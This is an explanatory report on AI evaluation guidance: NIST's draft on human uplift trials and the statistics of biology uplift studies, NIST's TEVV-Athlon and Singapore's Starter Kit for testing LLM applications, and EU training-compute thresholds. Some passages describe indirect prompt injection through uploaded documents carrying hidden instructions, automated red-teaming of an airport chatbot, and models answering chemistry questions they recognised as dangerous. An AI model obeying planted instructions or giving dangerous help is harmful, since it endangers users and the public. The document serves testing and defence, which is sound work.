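The procurement board may also want to know whether the agency's programmers repair more defects with a model than without one. Measuring this difference, called uplift, takes an experiment with people. NIST SP 2400-801 covers such evaluations. It is an initial public draft, dated 24 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. As with NIST AI 800-2, a contract or study plan that cites the draft should give its date.

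Researchers in medicine and economics have used the draft's basic method, the randomised trial, for decades. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the method carries over to AI. In July and August 2025, the team, led from the research organisation RAND, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Fourteen worked at US institutions and only one worked for an AI company. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants.

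### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

Uplift is a difference between two success rates, one for people with the AI system and one for people without it. A benchmark measures neither. Model B repaired 52% of the payroll defects on its own. Suppose the agency's programmers, given a day per defect, repair 60% without it. What happens when they get the model depends on how its successes overlap with theirs:

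- If the model repairs only defects that they would have repaired anyway, they stay at 60%.
- If its successes are unrelated to theirs, and they can always tell a good repair from a bad one, they reach about 81% (1 − 0.40 × 0.48).
- If they accept bad repairs, or lose hours checking them, they may fall below 60%.

So a score of 52% is compatible with a gain of 21 points, no gain or a loss. A loss is a real possibility. Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies found no improvement, citing one by Becker and colleagues.

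Researchers can also give benchmark questions to people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The study measured uplift in the proper sense because it compared people who had the models with people who did not. However, it tested only whether they answered questions correctly, and someone who can answer a question about laboratory work may be unable to do the work.

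### Designing a randomised uplift study

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the test into a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks of a kind that could be misused. Half had language models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Hong also co-wrote the interview paper, so the two papers are not fully independent where they agree on method.

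Participants should resemble the people the decision is about. The agency can recruit its own programmers, but nobody can recruit the malicious novices a biosecurity study is meant to represent. Hong and colleagues used substitutes, 81% of them undergraduates, whose motives and persistence may differ from an attacker's. Cost is another reason for using substitutes. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

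How much AI helps a person depends on their skill with AI as well as their skill at the task. Someone who has never used a language model may gain little from one today and much more after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. Researchers can also measure people's experience with AI beforehand and make sure each group has a similar mix.

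Researchers should randomly assign participants to the AI group or the comparison group, because people who volunteer to use AI may already be better at the task. The tools the comparison group may use depend on the research question. Comparing a new model with only the internet shows how much AI helps in total, while comparing it with last year's model shows how much the new release adds. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers will misinterpret the result if the report doesn't say which one the researchers used.

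Keeping the comparison group away from AI is also hard, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial probably can't get the drug elsewhere. Hong and colleagues supplied the computers and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI for the study, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Paying people for success makes their effort more realistic, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. Some of the interviewed experts recommend an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

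**Task and AI system.** Hong and colleagues gave participants objectives without instructions and let them try each task as often as they liked. Any study can test only a few routes to a goal, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others.

The AI system should ideally stay the same throughout a study, but a developer can update a model or its safety filters without notice. One expert found that a model his team planned to study had begun refusing more requests. In the laboratory trial, participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The trial therefore estimates the effect of access to that summer's leading models but cannot show which model helped most.

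**Outcome.** Researchers should choose one main outcome before they see any results. If they test five independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and the AI affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main outcome was completing all three tasks at the core of the workflow.

**Blinding.** Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the people who judge the results don't need to know. In this trial, assessors scored each attempt without knowing the participant's group, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The agency could likewise remove names and chat records from each repair before a programmer reviews it.

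The main analysis should keep all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who drop out. Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. If the AI group had lost mostly its weakest members, comparing only those who stayed would have made the AI look more useful than it was.

### What Hong and colleagues found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The ratios below divide the AI group's success rate by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often.

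| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Task with the largest apparent benefit, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Same task, people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| All three core tasks, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
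| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The P value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested four individual tasks, and a common correction for four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. They also calculated the P value without people who had poor attendance, although they excluded about the same number from each group.

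The last two rows come from a statistical model the researchers fitted after seeing the data. It combines all five tasks with partial pooling, the technique NIST AI 800-3 uses for test items, and allows for differences in skill between participants. The estimate of 1.42 means that a typical task would have about 1.4 times as many successes with AI as without it. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the evidence is not strong. Cubing 1.42 does not give a valid ratio for the whole workflow. The result would be 2.9, while the researchers' estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32.

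The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because someone who fails an early step also misses all the later ones. On the task where AI appeared to help most, the AI group also finished about six days sooner.

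The chat records suggest why the gains were small. The models gave usable instructions for some procedures, but on one task they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. This suggests that the opinions of people who aren't using a model are a poor substitute for testing its usefulness in a trial.

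### What a null result can and cannot show

The statistical power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, as in the earlier formula for benchmark items.

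| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1% (1.42 times) | About 2,000 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 50% | 71% (1.42 times) | 82 |

Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 138 people per group. Hong and colleagues had about 77, so their chance of detecting it was only a little over 50%. If 16% of participants drop out and are counted as failures, as roughly happened in their study, the rates fall to 4.2% and 12.6%, and detecting the difference takes about 168 people per group.

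The first and last rows show that a 1.42-fold improvement takes about 25 times as many people to detect on a hard task, where the comparison group succeeds 5% of the time, as on one where it succeeds half the time. Researchers can need fewer people by choosing an outcome that more participants will reach, such as an intermediate step, but a decision-maker worried about the finished product then has to guess how much that step matters.

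Statistical power is useful for planning a trial, but confidence intervals are more informative once the results are in. An exact 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate extends up to about 13%. If the true rate had been 15%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%. If it had been 10%, the chance would have been about one in ten. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not enable a large share of such novices to finish the workflow in eight weeks.

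Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but may have helped modestly, which is about as much as the data support. The result does not show that the models had no effect, because the interval for the ratio includes both a completion rate three-quarters lower than the internet group's and one more than two and a half times as high. The result also does not apply to trained biologists, people with a year to spend, or anyone much better at getting answers out of a model, since capability elicitation applies to users as well as evaluators.

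A developer that wants to use a null result as evidence of safety should decide in advance how large an effect the study must rule out. For example, it could aim to show that a model raises a 5% success rate by no more than five percentage points. If the model adds nothing, a study would need about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below that limit, using a one-sided 5% test. Without a limit, a developer could present a nonsignificant result from a small study as reassurance, even though a study that small would probably have missed a real effect.

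### What DualChem's scores say about uplift

Scale AI and CAISI took a cheaper approach with their chemistry benchmark, DualChem. Its 600 questions have both legitimate and potentially harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Models generally answered about half correctly, and the best model answered 67% correctly.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. The published scores do not measure that, because they are scores for models, with no comparison group. A model that scored 67% might add very little if novices could already answer 60% of the questions with a search engine, but it might add a lot if they could answer only 10%, provided that they could ask the right questions and recognise a wrong answer. Scale could measure this uplift by giving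 a random half of a group of novices access to a model and having everyone answer a sample of the questions. The result would still cover only answering questions about chemistry, and the laboratory trial shows that practical uplift can be much smaller.

DualChem is more informative about safeguards. Scale found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Researchers expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Because a model gives no help with a question it refuses, the low refusal rates suggest that safeguards did little to reduce whatever uplift these models could provide.

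The scores can also help evaluators decide which models to spend trial money on. If a model scores poorly on DualChem even after an evaluator has elicited its best performance, it is unlikely to help a novice much with the same material. Models that score far higher than their predecessors are good candidates for a study with people.

### Cost, delay and ageing results

Trials are expensive mostly because they take up a lot of people's time. Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours per person and nearly 24,000 hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, paying the participants would cost about $600,000, before any spending on staff, equipment or supplies. The payments would rise to about $1.1 million with 138 people per group, and to more than $15 million with 2,000 per group, which exceeds CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

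Trials also take a long time to produce results. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By the time NIST released its draft on uplift, the models in the trial were well over a year old. Repeating a trial means recruiting new people, whereas an evaluator can rerun a benchmark on each new model. DualChem was also slow to build, since Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, but testing the next model on it should be quick.

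While researchers wait, models improve, people get better at using them, and ordinary software gains AI features that change what "without AI" means. The first two changes would tend to increase uplift, so the 13% upper limit from the 2025 trial may not hold for a model released in late 2026. The third can hide a large total change. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 8%, 12% and 18%. If each study compares a new model only with the previous one, the reported gains are 3, 4 and 6 points, and no study reports the full 13-point gain over working without AI. Researchers can prevent this by keeping a group without AI for as long as they can, alongside a group using the tools that people currently use.

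The interviewed experts suggested ways to save time and money. Pilot studies can use AI agents instead of people to find badly designed tasks, although the agents' behaviour can't replace data from real participants. Groups of organisations could share libraries of tasks. Developers could keep a fixed version of a model available until a study ends.

One expert also pointed out that companies often release a product in stages, which creates a comparison group at little cost. This would suit the agency well. If it has 200 programmers in 20 teams, it can draw lots to choose ten teams to get model B for the first three months, then compare the number of sound repairs per programmer between the two groups. Assigning whole teams reduces the risk that colleagues will share the model's answers across groups, but it makes the estimate less precise because members of a team tend to perform alike.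 With a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the 200 programmers give about as much information as 105 whose results are uncorrelated.

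## NIST and Singapore guidance on testing AI applications

People usually use language models through applications, where other software controls the model's input and which of its answers reach the user. NIST and Singapore's IMDA have both published guidance on testing these applications. NIST describes how to design an assessment, while IMDA lists common risks and recommends tests for each.

Suppose a benefits office builds an assistant that answers questions about housing support and disability payments. When a claimant types a question, an input filter screens it and a search program looks for the relevant rule in the office's documents. A language model then writes an answer from the search results, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An output filter checks the answer before the claimant sees it. The office also gives the model a system prompt, which contains standing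 instructions on tone and topics to avoid.

### Why the model and the application need different tests

Suppose the search finds the right rule for 85% of questions. The model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right rule, and 20% of the time when it does not, because it learned some rules in training. The assistant is then right on 84% of questions (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20). A model that was right 99% of the time with the right rule would raise this only to 87%, while a search that found the right rule for 95% of questions would raise it to 91%. Tests of the model alone would not have shown that the search was the weak point.

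The other parts of the application also affect the results. If the input filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate questions, perhaps because they mention violence at home, the share of questions that get a correct answer falls from 84% to about 80%. If the office lets the assistant look up claimants' files, the assistant may reveal one person's income to another, which the model alone could not do because it never had the files. Claimants also leave out facts that a test question would include, such as whether they live with a partner.

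An application can also be safer than its model, since filters may stop harmful answers. The model's test results still help testers decide what to test in the application. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) lists these results among the factors for judging how likely a risk is. Another factor is fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), which can weaken a model's safeguards.

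IMDA recommends both output testing and component testing. Output testing checks whether the application's answers meet expectations, without examining how it produced them. Component testing tests one part alone or switches a part off to see what changes. In the example, the assistant answers 3% of questions correctly without having found the right rule. Output testing would count these as successes, but the assistant may get them wrong once the rules change, because the model is relying on memory. The office could find such cases by checking which documents the search returned for each question.

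### The four stages of NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST AI 200-2 is an initial public draft, which NIST announced on 7 August 2026 in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). NIST took comments until 6 October, and no later version seems to have appeared. The framework is meant for many kinds of AI, from statistical models to agents. An organisation uses it to design its own assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The framework contains no list of tests that every system must pass.

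In a TEVV-Athlon, evaluators test a system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks. The Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft includes a constructed example and practical advice on running an assessment. The four stage names below come from *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), and the benefits office example shows how an organisation might work through the stages.

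**Articulate and organise.** The organisation states its objectives and plans the evaluation around them. The office might write:

> Decide whether, from January, the assistant can answer housing questions without staff checking each answer. Claimants should learn the correct next step.

The second sentence changes what the office has to test, because an answer can be correct and still leave a claimant unsure what to do.

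**Define and construct.** The organisation then decides what to measure and how. The office might choose these Blocks, Events and Tools:

| Block | Event | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Staff put 200 past questions to the assistant | An answer key written by benefits advisers |
| Claimants' understanding | Sixty claimants use the assistant, then choose their next step | A short questionnaire |
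| Handling of unusual cases | Advisers play claimants with complicated circumstances | A checklist for reading the transcripts |

**Apply and measure.** Suppose the office runs the tests and the assistant answers 184 of the 200 past questions correctly (92%), but only 39 of the 60 claimants choose the right next step (65%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points).

**Synthesise and interrogate.** The organisation interprets the results to support a decision. Averaging 92% and 65% would hide the gap between them, which is the most useful finding. Suppose the transcripts show that most of the claimants who went wrong had left out a fact about their household, so the assistant answered the question they typed but the answer did not fit their situation. The office could have the assistant ask about the household first, then repeat the session with new claimants before deciding about January.

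According to Marks, NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, and warns of Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure can stop being good once it becomes a target. For example, the office might promise its supplier a bonus if the assistant scores 95% on the 200 past questions. If the supplier had those questions, it could add their answers to the assistant's documents, which would raise the score without improving the assistant on other questions.

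Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks managers should ask what an evaluation proved instead of whether the system passed. He would ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what limited the results and what they did not test. These questions are also useful to a buyer who has only a supplier's report.

NIST had already used model testing, red-teaming and field testing together in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI pilot, ARIA 0.1 (NIST, 2025). The pilot combined the judgements of expert annotators with the impressions of people who tried the systems. In the office's case, an expert might rate an answer as accurate while a claimant rated it as confusing, and the office would need to know both.

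### The risks and tests in Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA published version 1.0 of the Starter Kit in January 2026. It covers applications that generate text, such as question-answering systems and summarisers, and focuses on testing before release, though IMDA also considers monitoring after release essential. The May 2025 consultation draft covered four risks, as Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* reported. Version 1.0 adds a fifth, bias in decision making.

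The first three columns below summarise IMDA's recommendations, and the last applies them to the benefits assistant.

| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to inspect | A test for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Knowledge of its own subject; response to questions outside it | Retrieval | Ask about a tax rule that is not in its documents |
| Bias in decision making | Comparison across groups; changing one attribute of a person | Model, system prompt, input filters | Ask the same question under two names |
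| Undesirable content | Type and frequency; ease of elicitation; excessive caution | Filters, system prompt | Ask for abuse aimed at a group of claimants |
| Data leakage | Type and frequency; ease of elicitation; excessive caution | Filters, system prompt | Ask for a neighbour's payment record |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to direct and indirect attacks | Filters, system prompt | Upload a letter that contains hidden instructions |

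An assistant that refused every question would leak no data and produce no abuse, so the office should also check for excessive caution. These checks should include harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a claimant asking for her own payment record.

IMDA does not expect every organisation to test all five risks equally. It advises them to list the ways people will use the application, check which risks apply to each use and judge how serious those risks are. Risks are more severe when an application is open to the public or affects vulnerable people, and more likely when nobody reviews its output. All three conditions apply to the benefits assistant if staff stop checking its answers.

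IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less here because only staff use the chatbot. That seems to underestimate indirect attacks, because a referral letter from outside the hospital could contain hidden instructions. IMDA recommends a small set of tests even for risks that an organisation judges minor, and for this chatbot those tests should include a few documents with planted instructions.

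#### How many prompts to use

As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases when the stakes are high. Even a perfect result on a set this size leaves room for a fair number of failures. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

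| Prompts, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

If the office accepts a failure rate of up to 2%, it needs about 150 prompts without a failure to show that the assistant meets this limit. Fifty prompts are enough to reveal a common fault, but they can't show that a serious one is rare.

IMDA also warns that trying enough prompts to catch very rare failures may be impractical, but it underestimates how many are needed. It states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. With that many prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%. The chance of seeing none falls to 0.01% only after about 92,000 prompts, which strengthens IMDA's conclusion.

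For rare failures, IMDA recommends red-teaming, because the testers can adapt to the application's replies. It uses the term broadly to include harmless probing, such as confusing questions from ordinary users. Red-teaming also suits long conversations, which fixed benchmarks handle poorly. IMDA lists the number of turns before the application gives an unsafe response as one measure. A red team looks for failures and does not sample typical use, so if it finds 12 ways to extract private data, the office can fix them but cannot estimate from the results how often claimants will encounter them.

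#### Choosing a grader

IMDA compares three kinds of automated grader. Rule-based programs are cheap and grade the same answer the same way every time, so they suit checking facts such as a weekly payment amount. A general language model can assess whether an explanation is complete, but its grades may be inconsistent. A model trained specifically for grading tends to be more consistent but takes more work to build and may not suit other tests. Like the International Network, IMDA advises having people check a sample of the grades.

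The choice of grader also depends on which errors do more harm. For one benchmark of harmful content, the developers of Singapore's testing software chose the grading model LlamaGuard-2-8B because it missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives they considered. A low miss rate is useful for screening, but it does not make the reported failure rate accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, and a grader catches 19 of them but also flags 10% of the acceptable ones. It flags 117 answers in total, so the reported failure rate would be almost 12%, although the true rate is 2%. Staff would have to read the flagged answers before the office could report a rate.

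#### Running the tests in Moonshot

That software is Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation, which ran Singapore's testing pilot with IMDA. The toolkit came out as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). IMDA is adding the Starter Kit's tests to Moonshot in stages.

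AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* takes users through a test for data disclosure. The user connects the application to Moonshot, selects a ready-made set of tests (a "cookbook"), sets up GPT-4o as the judge and chooses how many prompts to run. Moonshot then produces a report with an overall grade from A to E.

The number of prompts should always appear next to the grade, because an application that leaks data on 2% of prompts has a 67% chance of leaking nothing in a run of 20 prompts, but less than a 2% chance in a run of 200. IMDA says that generic benchmarks will not cover data leakage, because what counts as sensitive depends on what the application can access. The office would therefore have to write its own prompts around its claimants' files, and use public collections mainly for ideas on how to word attacks.

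The software may also lag behind the guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes the earlier version of the guidance, which covers four risks, so an office that ran only the tests listed there would not test for bias in decision making.

### What Singapore's work with companies found

The Starter Kit is based on insights from the Global AI Assurance Pilot (PR Newswire, 2025), which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. More than 30 companies took part in the pilot's tests of real applications, and over 60 later commented on the draft kit.

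One of the applications was AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions about Changi Airport. The testing company Prism Eval attacked it with software that wrote a prompt, scored the reply and refined the prompt to try again. The airport and the testers chose six categories of bad behaviour to look for, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. IMDA concludes that this kind of testing can find unusual cases that people would struggle to think of. Its summary does not give a failure rate for AskMax, so it does not show how safe the chatbot was.

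Singapore Airlines' search assistant is closer to the benefits assistant because it also retrieves documents before answering. IMDA worked with the airline and the testing company Resaro on an outside evaluation of the assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the methodology as a reference for testers of similar applications. The benefits office could adapt it but would have to replace the questions about flights with its own.

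CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, struggled to decide where to begin. With guidance from IMDA and Deloitte, it listed how people used the product and settled on three main risks. The most important was inaccurate emissions figures. The others were leaks of customer data and attempts to make the software report zero emissions. A general list of risks would probably have included manipulation, but it took knowledge of the business to see that someone might want the software to report zero emissions.

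In an earlier exercise, in November and December 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural bias in their own languages. They found that biased answers were not uncommon in everyday use, even when nobody tried to provoke them. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in situations involving caregiving. Many benefits claimants are carers, so a benefits office should include ordinary questions about caring in its bias tests, as well as hostile prompts.

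### Two test plans for the benefits assistant

NIST's stages start from the office's objectives, so they led to the session in which 60 claimants chose their next step. An office that used only those stages might never test whether a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter can take over the assistant, because nobody had made that an objective. The Starter Kit would prompt that test, but an office that tested only for the kit's five risks might release an assistant that gave accurate answers to claimants who then filled in the wrong form.

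The difference is partly in emphasis. IMDA mentions pilots with early users as a further form of testing, and an office using NIST's framework could easily include attacks among its Events. Using the five risks as a checklist makes sense during NIST's second stage, when the office decides what to measure.

The kit's two bias tests also show why specific methods are useful. Perturbation testing looks for disparate treatment by changing one attribute, such as a claimant's name, while parity testing looks for unequal results across groups. Suppose the assistant ignores names and so passes the perturbation test, but answers 90 of 100 questions from tenants correctly and only 78 of 100 from people in temporary accommodation. The 12-point gap has a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 points, so it is probably not just chance. The cause may be that the office's documents contain little about temporary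 accommodation, which changing names would not reveal.

The two documents also treat test results differently. IMDA asks organisations to set a pass mark before testing and check whether the application meets it. If the office had set 90% for accuracy, the 92% score would pass. Under NIST's last stage, the office would also have to explain why so many claimants went wrong after using an accurate assistant. But an office that decides what is good enough only after testing may talk itself into accepting a poor result, especially if it has already announced a launch date. It should write down pass marks for both accuracy and claimants' understanding before it starts, as IMDA recommends, and still investigate results that pass.

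### Flexibility and comparability

Two suppliers can follow either document faithfully and still produce scores that a buyer cannot compare. Suppose each supplier's benefits assistant answers 96% of simple questions and 72% of complicated ones correctly. The first supplier uses a test set in which 80% of the questions are simple, and reports a score of 91%. The second uses a set in which 40% are simple, and reports 82%. The buyer would probably choose the first supplier, even though the two assistants are equally good.

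A statement that an application "passed" the Starter Kit's tests means little without the pass mark. IMDA states that no single baseline can apply to all applications and that each organisation must set its own, so one supplier may have set its pass mark at 95% and another at 80%.

The drafters accept this mainly because applications differ so much. IMDA points out that a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a general customer enquiry service. NIST similarly says that the wide variety of AI uses calls for a flexible approach. NIST is also avoiding detailed prescriptions in its proposed testing standard because it expects testing methods to keep changing quickly. Marks adds that standard checklists encourage organisations to complete the process without learning much about the risk.

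These are good reasons for letting organisations choose their own topics and pass marks, but weaker ones for letting each decide what to report. If both suppliers gave separate scores for simple and complicated questions, the buyer could see that the two assistants performed identically. It could also work out a score for its own claimants. If 60% of their questions are simple, either assistant should answer about 86% correctly (0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 72%). The suppliers would have to define "simple" in the same way, but agreeing on that is much easier than agreeing on a complete test.

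Shared tests would make results even easier to compare. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme provides shared tests for models, but not for the applications that organisations build on them. IMDA lists core benchmarks for common situations, partly to give similar applications a shared reference point. In January 2026, its benchmarks for Singapore's law and for facts about Singapore and South-East Asia were still in development. IMDA lists no benchmarks for data leakage or bias in decision making, because it considers both too dependent on context.

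A buyer can run its own tests without waiting for these benchmarks. The benefits office could give both suppliers' assistants the same private set of its own questions, as the software agency did with its payroll defects. Each supplier could still test its product however it liked during development.

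## European Union guidance on training compute and model architecture

A regulator may need to decide which models to watch before they are finished and can be tested. The European Union decides mainly by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models the obligations cover, how to estimate their compute and who has to report it.

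The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines. It describes the same 10²³ FLOP threshold, so the dates are probably a mistake rather than a sign of a new version.

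### The three thresholds

| Threshold | What it indicates | Source of the figure | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | A general-purpose model | Guidelines | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A general-purpose model presumed to pose systemic risk | AI Act | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
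| A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's compute | The modifier becomes a provider | Guidelines | Document the modification; all the duties above if the original model poses systemic risk |

The Commission chose a threshold of 10²³ FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data. It checked eight models of roughly this size, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the model's size. A model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, while one with 600 million exceeded it because its developer used eleven times as much text.

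The consultation draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models it wanted to cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the higher threshold and another 126 that might have.

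The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its developer trained it with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

The AI Act classifies models as posing systemic risk if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold this way. According to an earlier set of answers from the Commission, its criteria include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

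### Notifying the Commission

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will meet it. A provider can know this before training begins, because developers reserve chips and choose the size of a model in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore asks providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general capabilities. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the provider arrived at it.

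It can be hard to say when a provider "learns" that it will cross the threshold, because a company may reserve enough chips for a large run and later cut the budget. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. They also want a clearer account of how certain the developer has to be.

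A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot base this argument on safeguards. If a model could help an attacker but refuses to, the Commission still classifies it as posing systemic risk and treats the refusals as part of how the provider manages that risk.

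### Estimating compute from the architecture

Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because a model does about two operations per parameter when it processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The developer gets 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

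Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's eight models was trained 164 times over on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The formula leaves out the computation used to relate each token to the others in the input. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this computation is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. That test seems to contain a mistake, because almost any language model would pass it. For a million-token input, one-twelfth is about 83,000, and even small models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

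Developers should compare the input length with the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. In a standard transformer, the extra work from long inputs is roughly n/(12w) of the work the formula counts, where n is the number of tokens in the input and w is the width. With a width of 16,000, inputs of 8,000 tokens add about 4%, which is safe to ignore, but inputs of 128,000 tokens add about 67%. A developer that trains for long on such long inputs should count the operations directly or estimate them from the hardware.

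### Estimating compute from the hardware

The second method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve. Suppose the developer uses 16,000 chips for 60 days (5.184 million seconds), and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. This gives 16,000 × (5.184 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

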